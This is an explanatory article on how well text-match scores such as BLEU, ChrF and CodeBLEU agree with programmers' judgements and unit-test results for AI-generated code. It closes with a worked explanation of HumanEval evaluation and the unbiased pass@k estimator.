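A character-based score like ChrF probably agrees better with programmers' judgements because it gives partial credit for similar names, such as `max_len` and `maxLen`, and doesn't depend on how the evaluator splits the code into tokens. It is also less likely to fall to zero on a one-line program. These properties reduce the penalty for harmless differences but don't help with detecting a wrong constant or operator.

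Evtikhiev and colleagues recommended ChrF as the standard metric for generated code, though they acknowledged it was far from perfect. ROUGE-L had a lower mismatch rate than ChrF on the Hearthstone dataset.

### Later studies of individual programs

Evtikhiev and colleagues released their grades but chose not to use them to test metrics on individual answers. Translation research suggests that a stable grade for a single output needs at least 15 assessments, and they had fewer than five per answer. *CodeBERTScore* (2023) and *MATCH* (Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025) used the CoNaLa grades to evaluate metrics on single answers anyway. *MATCH* introduces a metric that compares code directly with the task description.

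Both papers report Kendall's correlation, which compares how the metric and the grades order each pair of answers. It is 1 if the two orderings always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they disagree, and −1 if they never agree.

| Metric | *CodeBERTScore* | Ghoummaid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.374 | 0.148 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.350 | 0.256 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.420 | 0.488 |
| ChrF | 0.470 | 0.507 |
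| CodeBERTScore | 0.517 | 0.577 |

Ignoring ties, a coefficient of 0.470 means that ChrF orders about 74% of the pairs the same way the grades do. For BLEU, the figure is 69% in the earlier paper and 57% in the later one. Both papers used the same collection of grades, so a gap this large probably reflects differences in how they calculated BLEU or selected the answers. In both papers, though, ChrF and ROUGE-L do better than BLEU and CodeBLEU. Random variation in the grades lowers every coefficient, so the order of the metrics is more informative than the values.

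*David vs. Goliath*, a 2025 study of newer models, evaluates programs in Scenic, a language for describing traffic scenes in a driving simulator. Functional tests are hard to write for Scenic. Eleven researchers with experience in the automotive field rated programs that five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote for 30 scenes. The researchers saw the code and a video of the resulting simulation.

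When scores and ratings were averaged for each of the five models, their Pearson correlation was 0.81 for both BLEU and ChrF, and 0.85 for edit similarity, which is based on the number of single-character changes needed to turn the candidate into the reference. For individual programs, the correlations were only 0.25 for BLEU, 0.26 for edit similarity and 0.34 for ChrF, so even ChrF accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the ratings.

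None of the system-level correlations is significant at the 5% level, which with five models requires a correlation above 0.878, although they look much stronger. When the researchers ranked the models by a combination of edit similarity and the share of programs that compiled, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model came out above Claude Sonnet 4, which the experts had preferred. *David vs. Goliath* recommends such scores only for a preliminary selection on a large test set, before people examine the best candidates.

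### The case for keeping text-match metrics

Despite their results, Evtikhiev and colleagues expected that researchers would still need automatic metrics alongside tests, because tests take a lot of work to write and each new language or kind of task needs its own.

The difficulty of writing tests is still a good reason to use text-match metrics in some fields. Ghoummaid and colleagues say tests are impractical to write for less common languages such as Verilog and COBOL, and for company code whose documentation isn't public. In Scenic, the same script can produce many different scenes, so a test would have to check whether each simulation matches the description. *David vs. Goliath* could check automatically only whether a script compiled and produced a simulation, and neither shows that the simulation matches the description.

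The work of writing tests is a weaker reason to use text-match metrics when the code is in a common language. Researchers have translated HumanEval, the Python benchmark with unit tests, into 18 other languages. MBPP-Eval, another dataset that Ghoummaid and colleagues used, has around 100 automatically constructed tests per task. Text-match metrics also need a reference solution, and if that solution runs, it can produce the expected output for any input. Lachaux and colleagues tested translated functions this way in 2020.

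Evtikhiev and colleagues were also concerned about small models, because if two models pass almost no tests, their pass rates give little indication of which is better. This was much less of a problem for ordinary Python by 2025. *David vs. Goliath* credits the Qwen2.5-Coder family, whose smallest model has half a billion parameters, with strong results on HumanEval.

Edit similarity also favoured the worse of two prompts when GPT-4o wrote scripts in Scenic, a rare programming language. When the prompt contained only the task description and the output format, the scripts scored 24.0, but none compiled. With a prompt that included documentation and reasoning steps, the score fell to 20.4, even though 23% of the scripts compiled and 10% produced a simulation.

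Their remaining argument was that some failures are closer to a solution than others. They gave the task of removing the `None` values from a dictionary `d`, with two candidates that fail:

```
print(dict((k,v) for k,v in d.items() if v)))
```

```
list(d.values())
```

Both snippets would fail a test. The first has an extra closing bracket, and with that fixed it would still remove zeros and empty strings, but a programmer could correct both mistakes in a few seconds. The second discards the keys and keeps the `None` values, so it would be little help as a starting point.

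Ghoummaid and colleagues repeat the argument, which still holds, that code with a small error can be valuable to an engineer who knows how to fix it. But crediting such code requires a metric that can identify which of two individual programs is closer to working, and text-match metrics agree with programmers least on individual programs. In the Scenic study, the highest correlation for any of these metrics was 0.34.

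Evaluators can also ask a language model to judge the code. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026), a study of automated code review, uses CodeBLEU to measure how closely revised code resembles a programmer's revision, and language-model judges to count quality problems. Correlations between the judges' counts and those of two people ranged from 0.395 to 0.684, depending on the type of problem.

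## How well the scores agree with test results

When several models take the same benchmark, the one with the highest pass rate often has the highest average BLEU score too, at least when the models differ widely in ability. BLEU does much worse at ranking a model's answers to a single task. If a model answers a task ten times and three of the answers pass the tests, a metric that tracked correctness would score those three highest.

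### Comparing scores with passes and failures

The simplest check is to compare the scores of a passing and a failing program for the same task. Over many such pairs, a metric unrelated to correctness would score the passing program higher about 50% of the time, and a perfect metric would do so every time.

Kendall's correlation, written τ, rests on the same comparison. *CodeBERTScore* defines it with C for the number of pairs that the metric orders correctly and D for the number it orders the wrong way round:

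τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

The share of correctly ordered pairs is then (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.4 means the passing program scores higher in 70% of pairs.

τ covers only pairs in which one program passes and the other fails, because two programs with the same test result have no correct order. Suppose two of a model's ten programs pass, and a metric gives those two the highest scores. The ten programs form 45 pairs, but in 29 of them both programs pass or both fail. The metric orders the other 16 correctly, so τ is 1.

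Other versions of the coefficient count the tied pairs in the denominator. Dividing by all 45 pairs gives 0.36, and tau-b, a common compromise, gives 0.60. Spearman's correlation, which compares the two rankings and gives tied programs their average rank, is 0.70. None of these values is close to 1, even though the metric has separated the programs perfectly. In a large sample in which half the programs pass, the highest possible value is about 0.71 for tau-b and 0.87 for Spearman. Both limits fall as the pass rate moves away from one half.

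Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, it becomes:

r = (mean score of passes − mean score of failures) / s × √(p(1 − p))

Here s is the standard deviation of all the scores and p is the share of programs that pass. This is called the point-biserial correlation. It reaches 1 only if all passing programs share one score and all failing programs share a lower one.

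The metric can produce ties too. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) compared the scores of different models' answers to the same task. Exact match gave both answers the same score in 98.8% of the comparisons, CrystalBLEU in 47.8%, BLEU in 16.8% and ChrF in 3.7%. A coefficient that leaves out tied pairs doesn't penalise a metric for failing to separate them, so it can overstate how well metrics that often score zero agree with test results.

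### A small example with two models

Suppose two models each write ten programs for the same benchmark. Two of model A's programs pass, and its mean BLEU is 20. Six of model B's pass, and its mean BLEU is 40. Within each model, the passing and failing programs have the same average BLEU.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mean BLEU, all programs | 20 | 40 |
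| Mean BLEU, passing programs | 20 | 40 |
| Mean BLEU, failing programs | 20 | 40 |

BLEU ranks the two models correctly, so it agrees perfectly with the tests at the system level. It doesn't help at the sample level, where a programmer with ten outputs from model B couldn't use their scores to find the six that work.

Pooling the programs from both models can hide this. In the simplest case, every program has its model's mean score. Pairing each of the eight passing programs with each of the twelve failing ones gives 96 pairs. The passing program scores higher in 48 pairs, lower in 8, and the same in 40. Without the ties, τ is (48 − 8)/56, or 0.71. All of this agreement comes from the difference between the models, even though it looks like good agreement on individual programs.

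Conversely, BLEU can distinguish working programs from failing ones within each model's output and still rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose it gives every passing program ten points more than every failing program from the same model, but model B's style differs from the references, which lowers its scores by 30 points. Model B would then rank below model A even if more of its programs passed.

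Pooling programs from different tasks can mislead in the same way, so a fair check of how well the scores agree with test results on individual programs should compare only programs written for the same task, preferably by the same model.

### Programs from one Codex model

*CodeBERTScore* uses a similar design. Its experiment uses HumanEval in four languages, with answers from a single model, OpenAI's code-davinci-002. For Kendall's correlation, the researchers compared only answers to the same task. They averaged the results over three runs.

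| Metric | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.481 | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.248 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.496 | 0.175 | 0.366 | 0.261 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.471 | 0.046 | 0.391 | 0.118 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.508 | 0.258 | 0.338 | 0.271 |
| ChrF | 0.532 | 0.319 | 0.394 | 0.302 |
| METEOR | 0.558 | 0.301 | 0.418 | 0.324 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.553 | 0.327 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

BLEU gave the passing program the higher score in about 74% of the untied pairs in Java, 70% in Python, 62% in JavaScript and 56% in C++, which is only slightly better than chance. CodeBERTScore ranged from 66% to 78%. METEOR, an older translation metric that gives recall more weight than precision, did about as well without a neural network.

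CodeBLEU, which adds syntax and data flow to BLEU's text matching, agreed with test results slightly better than BLEU in three languages and slightly worse in Python, so the additions made little difference.

Many of the gaps in the table are too small to show which metric is better. CodeBERTScore leads BLEU by 0.029 in Python, but the standard deviation over the three runs was 0.083 for BLEU and 0.090 for CodeBERTScore. The researchers had also tuned CodeBERTScore for the benchmark by choosing a different layer of the network for each language. CodeBERTScore's lead of 0.215 over BLEU in C++ is much harder to attribute to chance.

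BLEU's results vary more between languages than most metrics' results do within one language. The reference solutions may partly explain this. The Java, C++ and JavaScript references came from another collection, HumanEval-X, because the project that translated the tasks hadn't translated the solutions. References in a style Codex seldom used would make BLEU less informative, but the researchers did not test this.

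The choice of coefficient matters a lot. BLEU's Spearman correlation in C++ is 0.301, nearly three times its Kendall value of 0.112. Within a single task, the limit of 0.87 means that a metric with a Kendall value of 0.112 could have a Spearman correlation of at most about 0.10. The Spearman value is probably higher because the calculation pools all the tasks, so BLEU also gains from giving higher scores on tasks that Codex usually solves. Judged by Spearman alone, BLEU would seem to work almost as well in C++ as in Python, where its Spearman correlation is 0.352.

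### A second set of correlations

In 2025, Ghoummaid and colleagues repeated the HumanEval comparison with answers from the same Codex model. They added two metrics: ICE-Score, in which GPT-4o rates the code directly, and their own metric, MATCH. They also used MBPP-Eval, a collection of Python tasks with about 24 answers each from various language models. It labels each answer with the share of tests passed rather than pass or fail.

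| Metric | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript | MBPP-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.460 | 0.140 | 0.361 | 0.219 | 0.132 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.492 | 0.202 | 0.388 | 0.238 | 0.150 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.464 | 0.245 | 0.382 | 0.207 | 0.250 |
| ChrF | 0.527 | 0.319 | 0.439 | 0.316 | 0.180 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.464 | 0.331 | 0.240 |
| ICE-Score | 0.616 | 0.509 | 0.341 | 0.540 | 0.275 |
| MATCH | 0.673 | 0.494 | 0.668 | 0.439 | 0.374 |

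For the five metrics that appear in both tables, the HumanEval values differ by less than 0.07. BLEU again did best in Java and worst in C++. By contrast, the same two papers reported very different BLEU correlations with the programmers' grades in the previous section. The close match on HumanEval suggests that the low values aren't specific to one research group's software, although both groups used answers from the same model and probably many of the same programs.

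On MBPP-Eval, BLEU's Pearson correlation with the share of tests passed was 0.128, so BLEU accounts for less than 2% of the variation in that share. The average answer passed about 28% of its tests. The share is harder to predict than a pass-or-fail result, because the metric also has to distinguish an answer that passes 40% of the tests from one that passes 50%. But using the share also removes many of the ties that lower correlation coefficients for pass-or-fail results.

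MATCH had an advantage over the text-match metrics. Unlike BLEU, it was trained on test results from the same benchmarks, although Ghoummaid and colleagues used separate answers for training and evaluation. CodeScore is also trained on test results. The version that takes the code and the task description as input, but no reference, had a Pearson correlation of 0.577 on MBPP-Eval, compared with 0.574 for MATCH. These results show that a program's text contains some evidence of whether it works, and that counting matching n-grams misses most of that evidence.

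GPT-4o's ratings agreed with test results far better than BLEU did in three of the four HumanEval languages, but in Python their Kendall correlation was slightly lower than BLEU's. Their Pearson correlation in Python was higher, at 0.315 compared with 0.274 for BLEU.

### A re-test with ten models

*CodeBERTScore* concluded that programs with a higher CodeBERTScore are more likely to work. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* tested that claim on answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. The ten models each answered 164 tasks from HumanEval and 257 from MBPP, both sets of short Python problems, for a combined total of 4,210 answers.

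The point-biserial correlation between CodeBERTScore and passing was 0.162. With so many answers, a correlation of that size is almost impossible to get by chance, but it is too weak to be useful. About 45% of the answers passed, and the scores had a standard deviation of 13 on a scale of 0 to 100, so this correlation means that passing answers scored only about four points higher than failing ones on average.

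Edit similarity, which counts typing changes, did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.186. BERTScore, the general language metric on which CodeBERTScore is based, had a correlation of 0.103. CodeBERTScore uses a neural network trained on millions of code files, but it predicted test results no better than edit similarity.

The re-test also found that CodeBERTScore correlates strongly with edit similarity, with a Kendall correlation of 0.72 and a Spearman correlation of 0.89. The paper suggests using it to estimate how much editing it would take to turn an answer into a target program. That estimate assumes the programmer wants to end up with the reference solution, but a correct answer needs no editing, however much its style differs from the reference.

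Another part of the re-test replaced variable names with generic ones. The average CodeBERTScore fell from 87.9 to 84.7 when only the answers had generic names, and rose to 90.4 when the references had them too. Renaming barely changed how the answers ranked, so CodeBERTScore handles names better than BLEU does, and its weak correlation with test results must have other causes.

The re-test's point-biserial correlation of 0.162 is not directly comparable with the Kendall value of 0.422 for Python in *CodeBERTScore*. *CodeBERTScore* compared pairs of answers to the same task by one model, while the re-test pooled tasks, benchmarks and models. Extreme scores can also strongly affect a point-biserial correlation. On HumanEval, StarChat2-15B passed 36.6% of the tasks but averaged only 50.0 on CodeBERTScore, while WizardCoder-13B passed 2.4% and averaged 73.7. StarChat2 averaged 80.7 on MBPP,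 so many of its HumanEval answers may have scored near zero for a reason unrelated to code quality, such as formatting.

### Decompiled programs

A decompiler tries to turn compiled processor instructions back into source code. In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) used decompilation to compare text-match scores with the code's behaviour without writing tests by hand.

The researchers generated 1,024 random C programs with Csmith, a tool for finding compiler bugs. Each program calculates a checksum, a number that depends on the values it computes. They compiled each program, had Meta's LLM Compiler model translate the result back into a higher-level form, and compiled that translation. They counted the translation as correct if running it produced the same checksum as the original program.

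They did this twice, once with compiler optimisation turned off and once at its highest ordinary setting, which rewrites the program to run faster. They used BLEU and CodeBLEU to compare the original processor instructions with those from the recompiled translation. The table covers only translations that compiled. BLEU-1 counts single tokens, and BLEU-4, the usual version, counts runs of up to four.

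| Setting | Metric | Mean score, correct | Mean score, wrong | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation (338 correct, 228 wrong) | BLEU-1 | 81 | 84 | −0.13 |
| | BLEU-4 | 77 | 77 | −0.03 |
| | CodeBLEU | 84 | 85 | −0.05 |
| High optimisation (643 correct, 276 wrong) | BLEU-1 | 71 | 71 | 0.02 |
| | BLEU-4 | 60 | 57 | 0.18 |
| | CodeBLEU | 80 | 75 | 0.35 |

Without optimisation, correct translations did not average higher than wrong ones on any metric, and they averaged slightly lower on BLEU-1. Translations with a BLEU score above 90 often produced the wrong checksum, while many with a score below 70 produced the right one. The strongest correlation with correctness, CodeBLEU's 0.35 with optimisation, accounts for about 12% of the variation in correctness.

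Misreading a single instruction can cause this kind of failure. The processor instruction `lea` calculates a memory address, but a decompiler can mistake it for an instruction that reads the value stored at that address. The resulting code looks nearly the same as the correct code, but the program continues with the wrong number.

Leaving out translations that didn't compile makes the test harder for the metrics, because broken code might have been easier to recognise. It also makes the test more informative, since a compiler already catches those failures without a reference. The result may not carry over fully to human-written code, because random Csmith programs are unlike ordinary software and the scores compare processor instructions rather than source code. Recompiling removes some differences in style before the comparison, which should have helped BLEU.

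A researcher who used average BLEU-4 to find out whether the model translates optimised or unoptimised programs better would also get the wrong answer. Among the translations that compiled, the mean score fell from 77 without optimisation to about 59 with it, but the share that were correct rose from 60% to 70%.

### Averages over whole models

BLEU appears to agree much better with test results when comparing models on the same tasks. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* gives each model's average BLEU and pass rate on both benchmarks, so readers can calculate how well the two measures agree across models.

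| Model | BLEU, HumanEval | Passed (%), HumanEval | BLEU, MBPP | Passed (%), MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 32.5 | 66.5 | 30.1 | 80.2 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 26.7 | 65.2 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.6 | 56.7 | 24.6 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | 26.0 | 59.8 | 12.8 | 36.6 |
| Magicoder-6.7B | 25.1 | 54.3 | 16.0 | 52.9 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 21.3 | 50.0 | 8.5 | 49.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 19.9 | 48.8 | 14.0 | 45.1 |
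| StarChat2-15B | 11.1 | 36.6 | 15.1 | 53.3 |
| WizardCoder-13B | 5.8 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| CodeLLaMA-13B | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

The Pearson correlation between BLEU and the pass rate is 0.96 on HumanEval and 0.87 on MBPP. Of the 45 pairs among the ten models, BLEU ranks 44 in the same order as the pass rate on HumanEval and 39 on MBPP. Two models passed almost nothing and also had very low BLEU scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Without those two, the correlation stays at 0.96 on HumanEval and falls to 0.79 on MBPP.

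CodeBERTScore, the metric the paper was written to examine, agrees with test results less well than BLEU when comparing models. Across models, its scores correlate with test results at 0.52 on HumanEval, a figure lowered mainly by StarChat2, and at 0.83 on MBPP. Evidence that CodeBERTScore is better at choosing between two answers to the same task therefore doesn't mean it is better at choosing between two models.

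The correlations can be strong for averages and weak for individual programs because many of the scoring errors on single programs cancel out in an average. A more capable model may also produce code that generally looks more like the references, because it follows the required format, uses the usual library functions and doesn't add unrelated text. That resemblance can raise the model's average score without showing which of its programs contain a bug.

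A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the model with the highest BLEU score passes the most tasks. Despite a correlation of 0.87, a researcher choosing by BLEU on MBPP would pick CodeQwen, which passed 61.9% of the tasks, over GPT-4, which passed 80.2%. GPT-3.5 also passed nearly 17 percentage points more than CodeQwen, although its BLEU score was seven points lower.

These models date from 2022 to 2024. In *PROBE* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues reported a similar pattern for CodeBLEU, using six models and 1,651 programming problems. They found that CodeBLEU scores were "broadly aligned" with functional correctness at the level of whole models, but warned that the metric can penalise correct programs whose structure differs from the reference and can't replace running the code.

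Two features of *PROBE* make the scores more likely to agree with test results. *PROBE* compares each program with at least three reference solutions, and as many as 250 for some problems, then keeps the highest score. This reduces the penalty for using an unusual method. The models also differ widely. In Python, the average share of tests passed ranged from 36% for the weakest model to 70% for the strongest, so even a rough measure could put many of the pairs in the right order.

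### Models that are closer together

*CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on concurrent Java programs, in which several threads run at once and may share data. The models ranged from the seven-billion-parameter Mistral to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark has 43 problems based on a textbook and 72 variants of them.

Running a multithreaded program once may miss an error that appears only when the threads take turns in a particular order. The researchers therefore used Java Pathfinder, a model checker that explores the possible orders within set limits and reports errors such as two threads waiting for each other forever. A program passed if it compiled and Java Pathfinder found no errors. The researchers then compared the pass rates with CodeBLEU scores, using only the metric's syntax and data-flow parts.

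| Model | Passed (%) | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4 | 57.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.8 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 54.7 |
| WizardCoder 33B | 41.7 | 45.8 |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 33.0 | 45.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 28.7 | 47.2 |
| Zephyr 7B | 3.5 | 53.1 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 3.5 | 35.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.6 | 50.3 |

Across all 23 models, CodeBLEU ranged from 35.7 to 57.9, and most scores were between 45 and 58. Mistral passed the tests for three of the 115 problems and WizardCoder for 48, but Mistral had the higher CodeBLEU, 50.3 compared with 45.8. Zephyr's CodeBLEU was within two points of GPT-4o's, although Zephyr passed the tests for four problems and GPT-4o for 69.

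Huang and colleagues concluded that CodeBLEU doesn't reliably reflect correctness. Their figures support this for individual programs: the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped substantially, and some incorrect programs scored higher than correct ones. For whole models, CodeBLEU agrees with the pass rate better than examples such as Mistral suggest, with a Pearson correlation of 0.72 over the 23 models.

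Much of that correlation comes from the models at the top and bottom of the list. The four models with the highest pass rates also have the four highest CodeBLEU scores, and the model with the lowest CodeBLEU score passed on only four problems. Among the eleven models that passed on 20% to 50% of the problems, the correlation is only 0.38, which could easily be chance with so few models. CodeBLEU also ranks Claude Opus 4.1 slightly above GPT-5, although GPT-5's pass rate was almost ten points higher.

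A pass in *CONCUR* doesn't guarantee that a program is correct. Java Pathfinder can find a deadlock, but it can't check whether a program does what the description requires unless someone has written that requirement into the code. When the researchers checked 115 passing programs by hand, 106 were correct. In two of the other nine, the threads never interacted as the task required. Errors in the pass results may have weakened the correlation slightly, but they can't explain how a model that passed on 3% of the problems still had an above-average CodeBLEU score.

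### Averages over different kinds of task

In 2020, Lachaux and colleagues reported TransCoder's average results for each of the six translation directions between C++, Java and Python. These averages contradict their statements that BLEU was relatively flat and did not correlate well with their test results.

| Translation | BLEU | Passed all tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Java to C++ | 97.0 | 80.9 |
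| C++ to Java | 85.4 | 60.9 |
| C++ to Python | 70.1 | 44.5 |
| Java to Python | 68.1 | 35.0 |
| Python to C++ | 65.4 | 32.2 |
| Python to Java | 64.6 | 24.7 |

BLEU and the tests rank the six translation directions identically, and the Pearson correlation is about 0.98. BLEU is flat only in the lower part of the table, where four directions are within 5.5 points of each other but have pass rates from 24.7% to 44.5%. Lachaux and colleagues may have had this in mind. Flat scores are hard to interpret even when they correlate well with pass rates, since few people would guess that a BLEU of 64.6 means three in four translations fail.

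The claim would need support from comparisons within a single translation direction. Liu and colleagues made one for Java to C++, in which two models differed greatly in BLEU but only slightly in test results.

Agreement between groups of tasks is unreliable. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) found the opposite pattern in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, which introduced a large benchmark of Python problems at three levels of difficulty. They compared each generated program with every human solution to the problem and kept the highest BLEU score.

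| Model | Measure | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | BLEU | 26.8 | 29.7 | 30.2 |
| | Tests passed (%) | 5.64 | 6.93 | 4.37 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | BLEU | 27.1 | 29.1 | 29.2 |
| | Tests passed (%) | 14.68 | 9.85 | 6.54 |

As the problems became harder, GPT-Neo passed fewer than half as many tests, but its BLEU score rose by two points. This is likely because harder problems have longer solutions with more routine code for reading input and running loops, which gives a wrong program more text to match. Comparing each program with many human solutions would add to this effect.

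BLEU also scored the smaller model higher on the interview and competition problems, although GPT-Neo passed more tests at every level. The BLEU gaps were only 0.6 and 1.0 points, too small to show which model was better by the standard Evtikhiev and colleagues later proposed. Both models were also very weak. Even on the introductory problems, GPT-Neo solved fewer than one in 20 completely, so the BLEU comparison was mostly between incorrect programs.

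*PROBE* found that both CodeBLEU and test results fell sharply as problems became harder, unlike BLEU in the APPS results. Nogueira and colleagues used stronger models and a metric that depends mostly on program structure. They also sorted problems by the complexity of the reference solutions, whereas the APPS levels reflect each problem's intended audience. Any of these differences could explain the reversal. Until someone tests them separately, a rise or fall in a text-match score between two sets of tasks can't show which set a model does better on.

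## Running the code: unit tests, HumanEval and pass@k

A unit test runs code on a given input and checks that it returns the expected output. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers began to score code models this way. One obstacle had been that the Hearthstone and Django datasets contained descriptions and reference solutions but no tests, so researchers who used them had little choice but to compare text.

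### The first benchmarks with tests

For *SPoC* (2019), Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues collected 18,356 C++ programs submitted to the competition website Codeforces, together with the tests for each problem. They paid 59 crowdworkers to describe every line in pseudocode, an informal English version of the code. A model then had to turn the pseudocode back into a working program.

Kulal and colleagues illustrate what text comparison gets wrong with `if (b)` and `if (b == true)`, which do the same thing when `b` is either true or false. If the longer line is the reference, the shorter one has no matching run of four tokens, so its BLEU score is 0. Instead of comparing text, they put each translated line into the original program in place of the human-written one and checked whether the program still passed its tests.

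A program can fail even when most of its lines are right. If each of 15 lines had an independent 90% chance of being correct, the program would work only about 21% of the time. The system therefore tried different combinations of candidate lines, starting with the most probable, until a program compiled and passed the public tests. That program then had to pass hidden tests, which the system couldn't use during the search. The main score, "success rate at B", was the share of programs the system solved within B attempts. It solved about 25% with one attempt and 44.7% with 100.

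In 2020, Lachaux and colleagues introduced computational accuracy, a metric that scores translations between programming languages by testing the translated code. The reference solution only supplies the expected outputs, so its wording doesn't affect the score.

Three benchmarks from 2021 extended testing to Python programs written from descriptions in ordinary language. The largest is APPS, for which Hendrycks and colleagues gathered 10,000 problems and 131,777 tests from coding websites. They reported the test case average, which is the mean share of tests that a program passes, and strict accuracy, which is the share of problems whose program passes every test.

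The test case average helped distinguish models that solved almost nothing, but it rewards guessing. If a problem's only possible answers are "YES" and "NO", a program that prints "NO" without reading the input may pass half of the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues expected that researchers might use strict accuracy alone once models became capable enough.

The other two benchmarks, MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) and HumanEval, contain shorter tasks. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports that MBPP has 974 crowdsourced problems with three tests each.

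### One HumanEval task from prompt to verdict

Chen and colleagues wrote the 164 HumanEval problems by hand because they had trained Codex on a large part of GitHub, where people had already posted solutions to many published problems. Each HumanEval problem has a function signature (the function's name and inputs), a docstring that describes what the function should do, a reference solution and unit tests, 7.7 on average.

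One task asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list. In shortened form, the prompt is:

```
def solution(lst):
    """Return the sum of the odd elements
    in even positions.
    solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) ==> 12
    """
```

Python counts positions from 0, so 5 and 7 are in even positions and the answer is 12. The model continues the prompt one token at a time. Left alone, it would go on to write more functions, so the evaluation software stops it when it starts a new unindented line with `def`, `class`, `if`, `print` or a comment sign. The software then joins the completion to the signature to form a whole function. Here is a correct completion:

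```
return sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)
```

The expression `lst[::2]` takes every second element, starting with the first. A model might also leave it out:

```
return sum(x for x in lst if x % 2 == 1)
```

This version adds up all the odd numbers and returns 13 for the example, so it fails. It would still have a BLEU score of 62.8 with the correct completion as the reference.

Running generated code is a security risk because a program may delete files by mistake, and some of the public code that Codex learned from may be malicious. Chen and colleagues therefore ran every sample in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. They used gVisor, which emulates the computer's resources instead of sharing the real ones, and added firewall rules that blocked all network connections except those the experiment needed. Inside the sandbox, the evaluation software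 runs the function on the test inputs, and the sample fails if it crashes or gives even one wrong output.

Chen and colleagues found testing most convincing as a way to judge code because developers use it themselves. In test-driven development, programmers turn the requirements into tests before writing any code, and consider the work successful when the code passes. Few organisations follow the method fully, but projects usually accept new code only after it passes some tests. Developers also care whether code is readable and secure, which HumanEval doesn't measure.

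Automatic tests also let Chen and colleagues check far more output than people could read. They trained another model to do the reverse task, writing a docstring for a given function, and graded 1,640 docstrings by hand because they had no automatic check. With tests, they could check 32,800 programs for a single model, 200 for each of the 164 tasks.

### Estimating pass@k

A code model usually chooses tokens partly at random, so it may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples for a task passes all the tests, averaged over tasks. Chen and colleagues took the idea from Kulal and colleagues, who used a similar budget of B attempts.

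The direct way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples for each task and count the tasks with at least one success. The result varies a lot between runs because one lucky sample can decide a task. Chen and colleagues instead drew more samples, n, counted those that passed, c, and calculated how often a random choice of k from the n samples would include a success.

Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(n, k) possible groups of k samples. A group contains no success if all its members come from the n − c samples that failed, and there are C(n − c, k) such groups. For one task, the estimate is therefore:

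pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If fewer than k samples failed, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1.

Suppose a model writes five programs, A to E, and only A and B pass, so n = 5 and c = 2. Three of the ten possible pairs (CD, CE and DE) contain no passing program, so the pass@2 estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

A simpler formula, 1 − (failure rate)², gives a pass@2 of 0.64 instead of 0.7. Three of the five samples failed, so the formula puts the probability that two attempts both fail at 0.6² = 0.36. This treats the samples as if the evaluator put each one back after drawing it, so the same failing program can count as both attempts. Of the 25 possible ordered draws, nine contain only failures, including CC, DD and EE. Removing the five draws that repeat a sample leaves 20, of which six contain only failures, so pass@2 is again 1 − 6/20 = 0.7.

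The true pass@2 could still be 0.64, as it would be if the model's real pass rate were exactly 0.4. But the evaluator has only five samples and doesn't know the real rate. If that rate were 0.4 and many evaluators each drew five samples, their estimates would average 0.592 with the naive formula and exactly 0.64 with Chen and colleagues' formula.

Their formula gives the right average for any pass rate p. The k samples in any particular group are independent attempts, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The fraction C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) is the share of all possible groups that contain only failures, so its average is also (1 − p)^k.

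The naive formula underestimates pass@k on average for every k above 1, unless the model always passes or always fails. For k = 2, the shortfall is p(1 − p)/n, or 0.048 in the example. It shrinks as n grows, so a model could appear to improve just because the evaluator drew more samples.

The evaluator has to estimate pass@k for each task before averaging. A model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves each task half of the time. But the first has a pass@2 of 50%, and the second has a pass@2 of 75%.

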